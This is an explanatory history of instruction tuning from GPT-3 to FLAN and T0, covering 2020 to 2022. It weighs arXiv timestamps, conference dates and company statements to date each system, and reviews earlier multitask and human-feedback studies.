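# Dating instruction tuning: the chronology from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, 2020–2022

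## Instruction tuning and the records that date it

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a language model to follow written requests. Its early history runs from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Three other systems came in between: Google's FLAN, the similar T0, and OpenAI's InstructGPT. Their papers appeared in that order on arXiv, a site where researchers post work without waiting for peer review, with FLAN in September 2021 and InstructGPT in March 2022. But outsiders were already using an instruction-following model from OpenAI in January 2021, eight months before the FLAN paper and fourteen months before OpenAI's own, so the dates of the papers don't show the order in which the work was done.

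### What the training changes

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Given a request, it produces a plausible continuation, which may well be another request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, gives an example. The prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered the prompt, beginning "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

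GPT-3's output is a sensible continuation of the prompt, because a web page that contains one such exercise probably contains several. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern", as if the prompt were text on a random web page (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022).

The example is OpenAI's own showcase, though, and it makes the base model look less capable than it was. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model in three settings without further training. The few-shot prompt held worked examples, typically 10 to 100 of them, the one-shot prompt held a single example, and the zero-shot prompt held only a description of the task. On the trivia questions of the TriviaQA test, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot, so it could do something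 useful with a description alone. It was less reliable on other tasks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, the FLAN paper, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) note that GPT-3 did much worse on reading comprehension without examples than with them. They suggest that bare instructions look too little like the text the model had learned from. There was therefore no single day on which a language model first followed an instruction, but a historian can date a training method or a particular system that used it.

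Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of a base model on requests, each followed by the answer a person would want. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that the objective is still to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. The training adjusts the model's parameters until an answer becomes the likely continuation of a request. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues rephrased existing research datasets as instructions, then tested the model zero-shot on types of task that they had kept out of the training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired people to write answers.

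Writing good answers is slow work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks people for something easier, which is to rank answers that a model has already produced. In the form that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used for InstructGPT, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those rankings by giving each answer a score. The scores have a definite meaning. If two answers A and B to the same prompt score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

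$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the SFT model it started as. PPO uses a score for the whole answer, while SFT trains the model to imitate a given answer one token at a time.

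The early InstructGPT models whose users supplied prompts for the paper were trained only on written demonstrations, as Ouyang and colleagues note. January 2021 is therefore a date for the use of SFT in a product, but it doesn't establish when RLHF was first used in one.

### One milestone, several dates

People who disagree about when something happened in this field are often dating different events. At least seven events could be treated as "the date" of a system like FLAN or InstructGPT.

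| Event | Record that usually dates it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Earlier papers, recollections | Whether anyone had it sooner |
| First working model | Recollections, bounds from other records | Often everything but a rough range |
| First outside use | Release notices, later company statements | When training ended |
| Announcement | Dated company post, same-day press | Whether outsiders already had the system |
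| Preprint | arXiv version date | How long the work had been finished |
| Conference decision | The conference's calendar | When the authors did the work |
| Conference presentation | The conference's program | Whether the authors had presented it elsewhere |

The idea is the hardest of these to date. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to recent papers but also to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control, and on that view it has no single starting date. The idea can be dated only if it is defined narrowly, for instance as the use of human rankings to make a language model carry out general requests.

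The events also do not have to happen in the order of the table. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT on January 27, 2022, the models had been in beta for more than a year on its API, the paid interface that outside developers use to access its models. Jason Wei gave a seminar talk at Stanford, *Finetuned Language Models are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, 2022), on January 20, 2022, four days before the conference that accepted FLAN sent out its decisions and three months before the conference itself.

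### What each kind of record can establish

The arXiv version date is the most dependable record available here, but it gives only the latest possible date for the work in that version. According to arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability*, the stamp marks the time at which the submitter clicks "Submit article". The work may have been finished a day or a year before that. Each later replacement becomes a new version, and the older versions stay public.

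The stamp gives a paper's submission date, which can be days earlier than its public release. Under the current schedule, set out in *Availability of submissions*, arXiv announces papers between six hours and a little over three days after submission, though holidays and moderation can lengthen the gap. The identifier takes its month from the announcement, so a paper submitted on the last day of a month can carry the next month's number. If authors pull back a paper and correct it before the announcement, arXiv creates no new version and the stamp shows the date of the final submission (*Submission Guidelines*). The date printed inside a paper is the least reliable, because it can simply be the day arXiv's software generated the file. arXiv recommends relying on the stamp in the left margin instead (*Why Does My Paper Give the Wrong Date?*).

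A more serious error is to assign the date of a paper's first version to the contents of its last. FLAN's first version appeared on arXiv on September 3, 2021, and its fifth, which arXiv now shows by default, on February 8, 2022. In the fifth version, Wei and colleagues cite a 2022 paper for the base model they used. That passage cannot have appeared in its present form in the September version, and the same may be true of results near it. September 2021 is a sound date for the method, but dating any particular number in the paper requires checking the first version.

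Conference records also help date these papers. FLAN and T0 were both submitted to the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose *Call For Papers* set the deadline for full papers at 5 p.m. Pacific time on October 5, 2021. (The conference's calendar gives October 6 because it uses universal time.) The experiments in a submitted paper must have been complete by then. The accepted version can include later results, because ICLR let authors upload revisions after seeing the reviews, during a discussion period that ended on November 22. The deadline is useful for dating a paper that reached arXiv after it, but adds nothing when a preprint came first, as it did for FLAN.

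The dates of conference decisions and presentations reveal little about when the work was done, because they come so late. ICLR told authors on January 24, 2022 whether their papers had been accepted, and accepted papers were presented at the conference from April 25 to 29, more than six months after the submission deadline.

ICLR hosts its papers on OpenReview. According to OpenReview's documentation page *Fields*, a conference can set the displayed creation, publication and acceptance dates to past or future dates. Two other fields record the true times of creation and last change, and nobody can edit them. The ordinary web page does not show the true creation date, so a date copied from it may reflect the conference's workflow.

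Release notices and company announcements show that outsiders could use a system by a certain day, but not when the company trained it, and they can be misleading about which system it was. OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for both the models in its paper and the models on its API in January 2022. In a footnote to its announcement that month, it explained that the API models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different" method from the one in the paper. The paper also has two public dates. Axios reported on January 27 that OpenAI had posted it on its own site that day, and it reached arXiv in March.

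Interviews with people who were present may reveal what no public record shows, such as when a team first saw a model work or why managers decided to release it. But people tend to remember events as closer together than they were, and they have reasons to claim an early role in a success. A recollection is more credible when it fits a dated document and when the speaker gains nothing from it.

The January 2021 date is a mild case of this, because OpenAI put it in writing a year later, after FLAN and T0 had come out. A company in that position has some interest in having been first. It counts in the date's favor that it appears in a footnote about which customers' prompts OpenAI had used for training, where the company was explaining its handling of data and not claiming priority. The main text agrees ("in beta on the API for more than a year"), but that statement also comes from OpenAI.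 The paper provides better support. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their prompts from people who were using the earlier models, so some such model must have been in use well before the experiments ended.

### Bounding work that has no date

When no record dates a piece of work directly, a comparison can help narrow the range, because it must come after the things it compares. Ouyang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets and had people judge the results against InstructGPT. T0's arXiv identifier dates from October 2021, and OpenAI published the findings on January 27, 2022, so the experiments very probably took place within a span of less than four months. This is not certain, because researchers sometimes share data privately before they publish.

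This bound dates only the comparison with FLAN. Baselines are often among the last things added to a paper, and InstructGPT had existed in some form for most of a year before the FLAN paper appeared. A reader who took the reference to FLAN as evidence that InstructGPT came later would have the order backwards.

The other method uses the authors' employers. A note on the first page of the InstructGPT paper marks two authors, Amanda Askell and Paul Christiano, with the words "Work done while at OpenAI". It gives Askell's current affiliation as Anthropic, another AI company, and Christiano's as the Alignment Research Center. Their contributions must predate their departures, which sets a latest date for part of the project, but only if a separate record dates the departures, because the note does not. The note also doesn't indicate how large that part was, and an author who left early may have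 helped to plan the study or may have run half of it.

Bounds of this kind seldom narrow a date to a day, and often not even to a month. They are most useful for checking recollections. If someone remembers a result as dating from the spring, but the paper compares it with a model from that autumn, the memory is wrong or concerns an earlier experiment.

This chronology gives the earliest documented date for each event, the kind of record that supports it, and the remaining uncertainty. OpenAI's first instruction-following model in outside use is dated to January 2021, based on a company statement made a year later. The day is unknown, and training ended earlier by an unknown amount. FLAN is dated to September 3, 2021, based on an arXiv timestamp. That date is exact for the first version of the paper but shows only that the model existed by then. The gap between the two dates is the time from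 OpenAI's release to the FLAN paper, so it cannot show which team had a working model first.

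## GPT-3: from preprint to paid service, 2020–2021

OpenAI made its instruction-following models by training GPT-3 further, so none of them can be older than GPT-3. Brown and colleagues submitted the first version of the GPT-3 paper to arXiv on May 28, 2020. OpenAI's web page for the paper has the same date, as do the first files in *GPT-3* (2020), OpenAI's public repository of samples and test data for the paper.

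Reference works disagree about when GPT-3 came out. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* dates its unveiling to July 2020. The mistake may come from arXiv, which now displays the fourth version of the paper, dated July 22. Epoch AI's database entry, *GPT-3 175B (davinci)*, gives the correct day, May 28, but treats it as the release of the model. OpenAI released only a paper, some samples and test data that day, and outside developers could not apply to use GPT-3 until two weeks later.

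### When training ended

Brown and colleagues do not say when GPT-3's training ended, so the date can only be estimated as a range. Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in monthly crawls from 2016 to 2019. The range starts at the last of those crawls, in an unspecified month of 2019, because the final training run cannot have begun before it.

The length of the run is also unknown. In the slides *GPT-3*, Subbiah, a co-author of the paper, puts the computation at thousands of petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second sustained for a day. A run of 3,000 petaflop/s-days, for example, would take 30 days at a sustained 100 petaflop/s but 10 days at 300. Brown and colleagues say that they used part of a Microsoft cluster, which is not enough to establish the speed.

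GPT-3's training had ended by May 28, 2020, when OpenAI posted samples of the finished model's output. GitHub records that OpenAI created the repository on May 18, so preparations for publication had probably begun by then. Training probably ended weeks earlier, because much work followed it. The team had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug in the filter left some of them in. Retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated how much the remaining questions had affected the scores. They also tested eight sizes of model on dozens of datasets and asked people to tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones.

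On May 19, 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors, built with OpenAI and for OpenAI's use (The Next Web, *Microsoft just built 'one of the top five most powerful' supercomputers*, 2020). The announcement is little help in dating GPT-3's training, because Brown and colleagues do not say whether they used this machine. If they did, it must have been running well before the announcement, since their paper came out nine days later.

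The paper's citations also do not establish that GPT-3 was designed in 2020. The team chose the model's size and the amount of training text partly from a scaling analysis published that year. But Jared Kaplan was the first author of the scaling paper and a co-author of the GPT-3 paper, so the team could have used the analysis before it was published.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcast Cheeky Pint that the company had GPT-3 and needed a product to keep raising money. He said staff wrote down about a hundred ideas before someone suggested an API. Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product and partnerships, gave a similar account to Karayev (2023) in *Fireside Chat with Peter Welinder*. He said his team considered translation systems, writing assistants and chatbots before settling on an API. The team then had to improve the API's performance, demonstrate it to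 hundreds of companies and find about ten launch partners.

All of this happened before June 11, 2020, and probably took at least two or three months. Neither man gave dates, though, and either may have been thinking of a smaller or partly trained model. The published summary of Welinder's remarks is also imprecise about model names, describing ChatGPT as GPT-3 released as a chatbot. The firm range for the end of training is therefore 2019 to May 2020. If the two men were recalling the full-size model, it was probably ready by March or April 2020.

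### Few-shot prompting and the zero-shot gap

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues put the task in the prompt instead. Subbiah illustrates the method with a puzzle, "tdaeef = ?", which means little by itself. The zero-shot prompt adds a request to unscramble the letters into a word. The one-shot prompt also includes a solved case, "pcirlaroc = reciprocal", and the few-shot prompt includes a further one, "elapac = palace". (The answer is "defeat".)

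Few-shot prompting predates GPT-3. A reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, pointed out that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had used the same mechanism. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger, and Brown and colleagues tested it on many more tasks. Another reviewer found the improvement unsurprising given the extra data and computing power, while a third called the ability unforeseen and recommended the paper for an award. May 2020 is a good date for the demonstration that few-shot prompting worked across a wide range of tasks.

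The benefit of examples varied a great deal from task to task, as these scores from Brown and colleagues show.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| HellaSwag (choice of ending) | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% |

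GPT-3's score on WebQuestions almost tripled when the prompt included example questions and answers. The examples covered other questions, so they could hardly have supplied the missing facts. GPT-3 must already have stored many of the answers but failed to produce them when given only the question. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike the text the model had learned from.

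The difficulty is clearer on LAMBADA, where the right answer is always a single word. An ordinary language model isn't given this rule, so it assigns some probability to longer continuations. A few examples make the rule clear. The comparison is imperfect because the zero-shot prompt had a different format from the others, and a single example lowered the score. On HellaSwag, where the model only had to choose between endings, examples made almost no difference.

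Even small changes to a prompt could affect GPT-3's performance. In the slides, Subbiah reports that its accuracy on four-digit addition rose from 25.5% to 91.1% when the numbers were written with commas, and credits the finding to Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, and the writer Gwern Branwen. A low score could therefore reflect a poor prompt as much as a missing ability.

Few-shot prompting was awkward for anyone who simply wanted to ask for something, because users had to find or write several good answers before getting one from the model. These examples also took up space in the prompt. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens at once, and a NeurIPS reviewer noted that there is little room for examples when each input is a whole article.

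Across 42 tests, GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy rose with model size, but its few-shot accuracy rose faster, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*. Scaling up therefore widened the gap between the model's performance with and without examples, so it was not an obvious solution to weak zero-shot performance. Instruction tuning was an attempt to close that gap through training, and the FLAN paper later used GPT-3's zero-shot scores as a point of comparison.

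Brown and colleagues were scheduled to present the paper at 6 p.m. Pacific time on December 7, 2020, 193 days after the preprint, according to the conference program. That morning, the organizers had named it one of the winners of the best paper award (Synced, 2020). In a press statement about the paper, Amodei said that GPT-3 could do many tasks "simply by asking the model in words, or by providing a few examples". GPT-3's scores do not support treating these two methods as equivalent. By the time of the conference, the API had been running for half a year, and one reviewer had complained about the amount of media attention.

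### How the API collected requests

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI invited developers to request access to a general "text in, text out" service (OpenAI, 2020, *OpenAI API*). The same day, Vanian described it as the company's first commercial product (Vanian, 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*). Developers would "program" the model by showing it a few examples of what they wanted, but OpenAI warned that success depended on how complex the task was.

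In the announcement, OpenAI also said developers could improve the model on a particular task by training it on a dataset of examples or by having it learn from "human feedback provided by users or labelers". OpenAI last updated the page in September 2020, so this wording could be later than June, but VentureBeat's launch report, *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, describes the same offer. OpenAI was therefore advertising human feedback as a way to adapt GPT-3 seven months before outsiders had access to its first instruction-following model. Neither page shows that any customer took up the offer.

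More importantly, the API gave OpenAI a supply of prompts that people had written for their own purposes, and these were often quite unlike the tasks in research datasets. People who wanted access first had to fill in a form about their background and reasons for applying, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by September 22, 2020 (OpenAI, 2020, *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft*). Developers who wanted to launch an app then went through a further review, in which OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky the app was and who would use it.

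Applications for the waiting list gave OpenAI a large written record of what people hoped a language model would do for them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues later collected customers' prompts and also had their labelers write new ones to match uses named in those applications.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was helping customers work with the model they had. OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (March 25, 2021) mentions a library of ready-made prompts for dozens of purposes, such as correcting grammar or extracting airport codes. It also describes a new classification service that searched a customer's labeled data for the closest examples and added them to the prompt. In effect, the service automated few-shot prompting for classification. On Cheeky Pint, Brockman remembered GPT-3 as "the world's best demo machine" and said people found impressive uses for it that were very hard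 to make reliable.

### When GPT-3 became a product

| Event | Date | Days after preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | May 28, 2020 | 0 |
| Private beta opens | June 11, 2020 | 14 |
| Free period due to end | About August 11, 2020 | About 75 |
| NeurIPS presentation | December 7, 2020 | 193 |
| OpenAI reports over 300 apps | March 25, 2021 | 301 |
| Waiting list ends | November 18, 2021 | 539 |

OpenAI released GPT-3 in a private beta 14 days after the preprint. The beta ran for 525 days before OpenAI dropped the waiting list and opened access to any developer. GPT-3 therefore took either 14 or 539 days to go from preprint to product, depending on whether the private beta counts as a product.

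VentureBeat names eight companies, including Reddit, Quizlet and Replika, that had piloted the API before its launch on June 11. Because the launch came so soon after the paper, some of those pilots may well have begun before the preprint appeared. When OpenAI removed the waitlist in 2021, it opened sign-up only to developers in supported countries and continued to review apps before they went live (OpenAI, 2021, *OpenAI's API now available with no waitlist*).

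Journalists used both definitions, sometimes in the same article. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reports the end of the waiting list and also describes GPT-3 as "publicly available since 2020".

The date GPT-3 became a paid service is less certain than either. OpenAI planned to make the beta free for the first two months, and Tech Monitor reported at the launch that the company had not settled its longer-term prices. If OpenAI kept to that plan, nobody paid before about August 11, 2020. Brockman believes the first paying user was AI Dungeon, a text-based adventure game, but did not say when it started to pay.

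The private beta is the better date for measuring how quickly a research result came into use. By March 2021, OpenAI counted more than 300 apps and tens of thousands of developers, and the API was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Choosing November 2021, when the waiting list ended, would leave out all of that activity, though that date does show when an ordinary developer could count on getting access.

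A historian has to apply the same definition of release to every system in the chronology. OpenAI's instruction-following models were in beta in January 2021, and OpenAI listed them among the past year's improvements when it ended the waiting list. Dating those models by their beta and GPT-3 by open access would place them ten months before GPT-3, even though they were derived from it.

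## Earlier studies of instructions and human feedback, 2017–2021

Two lines of research led to instruction tuning, so it has at least two starting dates, both earlier than GPT-3. In one line, researchers trained a single model on many tasks in a common text format, and by June 2018 they were describing the tasks to the model in words. In the other, researchers trained models on people's preferences, and by June 2017 this worked for neural networks that played video games.

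The goal of a machine that carries out varied tasks from instructions dates back to a 1960 paper by John McCarthy, according to *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021). It is more useful to ask when researchers first tried the method. Three criteria help to separate the candidates: whether the model received a description of the task in ordinary language, whether researchers trained it on such descriptions, and whether they then tested it on tasks they had kept out of the training. FLAN met all three in September 2021.

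### Many tasks in one text format

In June 2018, McCann, Keskar and colleagues, in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, turned ten language tasks into questions about a piece of text. For example, they gave the network an English sentence and asked for its German translation. A single network learned all ten tasks together, with no task-specific parts. McCann and colleagues wrote that the questions would let a model generalize to "completely new tasks through different but related task descriptions", which is the central idea of instruction tuning.

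Without further training, the network scored 62% on a new dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and 82.1% and 80.8% on judging the tone of Amazon and Yelp reviews, but it had already learned both tasks from other datasets. McCann and colleagues trained it again for new tasks, such as translation into Czech, so their experiments did not test whether it could do a new task without further training.

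McCann and colleagues came closest to testing a held-out task with relation extraction, which means finding a stated fact of a given kind, such as who illustrated a book. The test questions covered kinds of fact absent from the training questions. The best network trained on this task alone scored 20.0 out of 100, and the best one trained on all ten tasks scored 34.7. The dataset came from a 2017 paper by Levy and colleagues, who had designed it to test unseen relations. If each kind of fact counts as a separate task, that paper arguably tested held-out tasks even earlier.

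In *UnifiedQA* (May 2020), Khashabi, Min and colleagues worked on a narrower problem, question answering. They trained T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion parameters, on eight datasets in four formats, including multiple choice and yes/no. They deliberately left out labels telling the model which format to expect. The trained model did well on 12 datasets it had not seen, all in the same four formats. They stayed within question answering partly because earlier models trained on many kinds of task had often done worse than a separate model for each.

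UnifiedQA received questions in ordinary language, such as "At what speed did the turbine operate?", which fits one passage about one turbine. These were not instructions in the sense used here, because an instruction has to describe a task that applies to many inputs.

### GPT-2 takes the Turking Test

By October 2020, GPT-3 had drawn attention to what a base model could do with a few examples. Efrat and Levy (2020), in *The Turking Test*, asked whether a base model could follow instructions instead. They named the test after Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and adapted some of the test's instructions from ones given to such workers. They tested GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They had applied for access to GPT-3 in June and were still waiting.

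| Instruction | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Write true, possible and false captions for a photo, given one caption (SNLI) | 0.4% |
| Write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph (SQuAD) | 0.2% |
| Write questions about a news story's highlights (NewsQA) | 4.2% |
| List all the nouns in a sentence | 9.0% |
| List the nouns that meet a condition | 3.5% |
| Write the *n*th word of a sentence | 2.0% |
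| Write the *n*th character of a sentence | 1.3% |

These scores are low even though Efrat and Levy marked generously. They ignored anything the model wrote after a correct answer, and for each task they reported the better result from two ways of generating text. Answering "the" every time would have scored 6.4% on the *n*th-word task, three times GPT-2's score. The model often continued the text it was given or repeated the instruction. In the news task, 49% of its outputs included a type of question the instructions had forbidden.

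The Turking Test used written instructions and new tasks but no training, so it cannot count as the first instruction tuning. It shows how badly a model of that size followed instructions without such training. Efrat and Levy thought that a larger model, or one "trained on instructional language", might do better. They also considered it possible that no amount of text would be enough.

### Training on task descriptions

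A month later, Weller, Lourie and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Task Descriptions*, trained models on descriptions of some tasks and tested them on descriptions of others. Their dataset, ZEST, contains 1,251 tasks, each a question about US presidents, dog breeds or national parks. For example, "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" can be asked about any park. They paired each question with about 20 passages.

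They used 538 tasks for training and 599 for the final test. When they reworded a question, they kept the new version on the same side of the split as the original, so no reworded test task appeared in the training set. A model got credit for a task only if it scored at least 90% across that task's passages, on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong answers. The best version of T5 reached that score on 12% of the test tasks. The human estimate was 42%, but it is rough because it comes from one of the paper's authors answering 55 tasks.

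ZEST passes all three tests, but its tasks are very similar to each other. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (January 2021), which used the dataset, gives "Are mountain bikes allowed at this national park?" as a training task and "Are there fish in this national park that live in caves?" as a new one. Both could reasonably be considered questions within a single task. Weller and colleagues deliberately chose a limited problem because they thought a system that could read descriptions of standard research tasks and do them well was far out of reach.

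Mishra and colleagues tried more varied tasks in April 2021. They collected the instructions that crowdworkers had followed to build existing datasets and divided them into 61 tasks, such as writing a question, answering one or inventing a wrong answer. They called the collection Natural Instructions. In the first version of the paper, they trained BART-base, a model with 140 million parameters, on 26 tasks and tested it on the other 35. They scored its answers from 0 to 1 by overlap with reference answers.

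BART scored 0.17 without instructions, 0.27 with a short prompt and a definition of the task, and 0.28 with the full instructions, which also included worked examples. Every version had trained on the same 26 tasks, so the improvement came from the instructions. But the improvement was modest. BART reached 0.63 when Mishra and colleagues trained it directly on each test task, so the instructions closed about a quarter of the gap. The held-out tasks were also somewhat familiar, because the training set included at least one task from every category.

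GPT-3, which was about 1,200 times larger than BART and had no further training, scored 0.14 with the prompt alone and 0.24 with the full instructions. The comparison may favor BART because GPT-3 tended to add unrequested text, which lowers an overlap score.

A later version of the paper changed the experiment to use 49 training tasks and 12 test tasks. Its "GPT3" results come from davinci-instruct, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models, while those in the first version came from the base model, davinci.

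Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning*, worked only on classification. They rewrote the labels of 43 datasets as 441 yes/no questions, such as "Is the tweet an offensive tweet?", and trained a 770-million-parameter T5 to answer them. They were stricter than most about what counted as unseen, tagging each dataset by its properties and never testing the model on a dataset with the same tags as a training dataset. A model trained on hotel reviews, for example, was not tested on movie reviews.

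The trained model beat a UnifiedQA model of the same size by an average of 3.3 points. Scores were the percentage chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. On 28.1% of the questions, though, the new model was worse by more than a point. Going from 220 million to 770 million parameters added 6.3 points, so Zhong and colleagues expected still larger models to do better. They suggested that researchers were underestimating GPT-3 by testing it without such training. OpenAI had by then been receiving prompts from users of its API for ten months, and Zhong and colleagues warned that the method might encourage companies with such APIs to collect their users' prompts.

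The third study from that April, *CrossFit* (Ye, Lin and Ren, 2021), covered 160 tasks but defined each one by examples rather than a description. The main experiment trained a model on 120 tasks, then trained it again on each of 20 new ones, using 16 examples per class for classification and 32 examples for most other tasks. Its results on the new tasks were on average 35% better than those of a model without the earlier training. This is good evidence that training on many tasks helps with new ones, but the study did not test whether models follow instructions.

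### Training on human preferences

The other line of research began with goals that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and the program learned to earn high predicted scores. The InstructGPT paper later used essentially the same formula for its reward model. Teaching a simulated robot a new behavior, such as a backflip, took about an hour of human time.

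Only the people in these experiments saw written instructions. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task before judging its clips.

Learning from human preferences began before June 2017. Christiano and colleagues list studies that used human ratings or rankings from 2011 onward, and they credit their basic approach to papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. The formula they used for comparisons dates from 1952. They scaled the approach up to much more complex problems than earlier systems had handled.

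In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (September 2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People picked the best of four outputs. In some experiments, the outputs were continuations of a passage from a book, and the judges looked for positive feeling or vivid physical description. About 5,000 judgments were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

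Summarization was harder, and models trained on 60,000 human judgments mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some judges treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, which would have trained the models to copy.

By this point OpenAI was using a reward model, PPO and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, all of which it later used for InstructGPT. But in the style experiments, GPT-2 learned to be cheerful or descriptive through training, without any instruction in the prompt. A user who wanted a different style would have needed a different model.

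In September 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues published *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for which they trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The dataset contains 64,832 comparisons in which people chose the better of two summaries. The researchers started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained a reward model, then used proximal policy optimization (PPO). They also worked more closely with the people comparing the summaries, who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

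People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised fine-tuning. This training succeeded partly because the models had learned to write longer summaries. After Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the preference for their models' summaries fell by about five percentage points.

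The models also wrote good summaries of news articles without training on any, though the task was still summarization. Two members of the team, Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu, were later listed first and second on the InstructGPT paper, so OpenAI's work on general requests drew directly on this experience.

### Candidates for the first date

| Study | First posted | Task described in words? | Trained on descriptions? | Tested on held-out tasks? |
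|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | June 2017 | No | No | No |
| McCann and colleagues | June 2018 | Yes | Yes | Only new datasets and relations |
| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | No | No | No |
| Khashabi and colleagues | May 2020 | No | No | Only new datasets |
| Stiennon and colleagues | September 2020 | No | No | Only a new kind of text |
| Efrat and Levy | October 2020 | Yes | No | Yes, with no training |
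| Weller and colleagues | November 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but closely related |
| Mishra and colleagues | April 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues | April 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes, classification only |
| Ye and colleagues | April 2021 | No | No | Yes, after further training |

The dates belong to the first versions of the papers, and some of the contents are later.

If instruction tuning only means training one model on tasks described in words, it began by June 2018, 39 months before FLAN. If the model must also handle held-out tasks, the earliest clear case here is ZEST, published in November 2020, only ten months before FLAN. If ZEST's questions are considered too alike, the start moves to April 2021, five months before FLAN. The choice also affects the comparison with OpenAI, because ZEST appeared two months before people outside the company were using its first instruction-following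 model, and the April papers appeared three months after.

Training on human feedback began in June 2017 if any deep neural network counts, or in September 2019 if only large pretrained language models count. None of the three preference studies trained a model to carry out whatever request a user might write, so if instruction tuning is defined that way, they do not make its start date earlier.

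## FLAN and T0: two studies submitted to the same conference in 2021

FLAN and T0 applied instruction tuning to much larger models than the April 2021 studies had. Google's FLAN had 137 billion parameters. T0 had 11 billion and came from BigScience, a year-long public research project. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reported that the project had 600 researchers from 50 countries. The first FLAN preprint is dated September 3, 2021, and the first T0 preprint October 15, 42 days later. Both teams submitted to ICLR, whose deadline fell between those dates, so they finished their work closer together than the preprint dates suggest.

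### How Google built FLAN

Writing dozens of new tasks would have taken a lot of work, so Wei and colleagues started with 62 existing datasets. They sorted these into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarization or judging the sentiment of a review. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with gaps for the details of each example. One template for natural language inference (deciding whether a statement follows from a passage) consists of the passage, the words "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that", and the statement. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by having the model write a movie review instead of judging whether one was positive or negative.

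For questions with a fixed set of answers, Wei and colleagues listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt. They did this because a model can express "yes" in many ways, and splitting the probability among them makes "yes" look less likely than it should.

The FLAN researchers continued training the base model on this mixture for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. That is roughly one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion tokens in the base model's original training. They used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset so that the largest ones would not dominate. *Introducing FLAN*, Google's public announcement in October 2021, presents the small number of updates as one of the method's advantages. Most of the human effort probably went into the templates and the tests.

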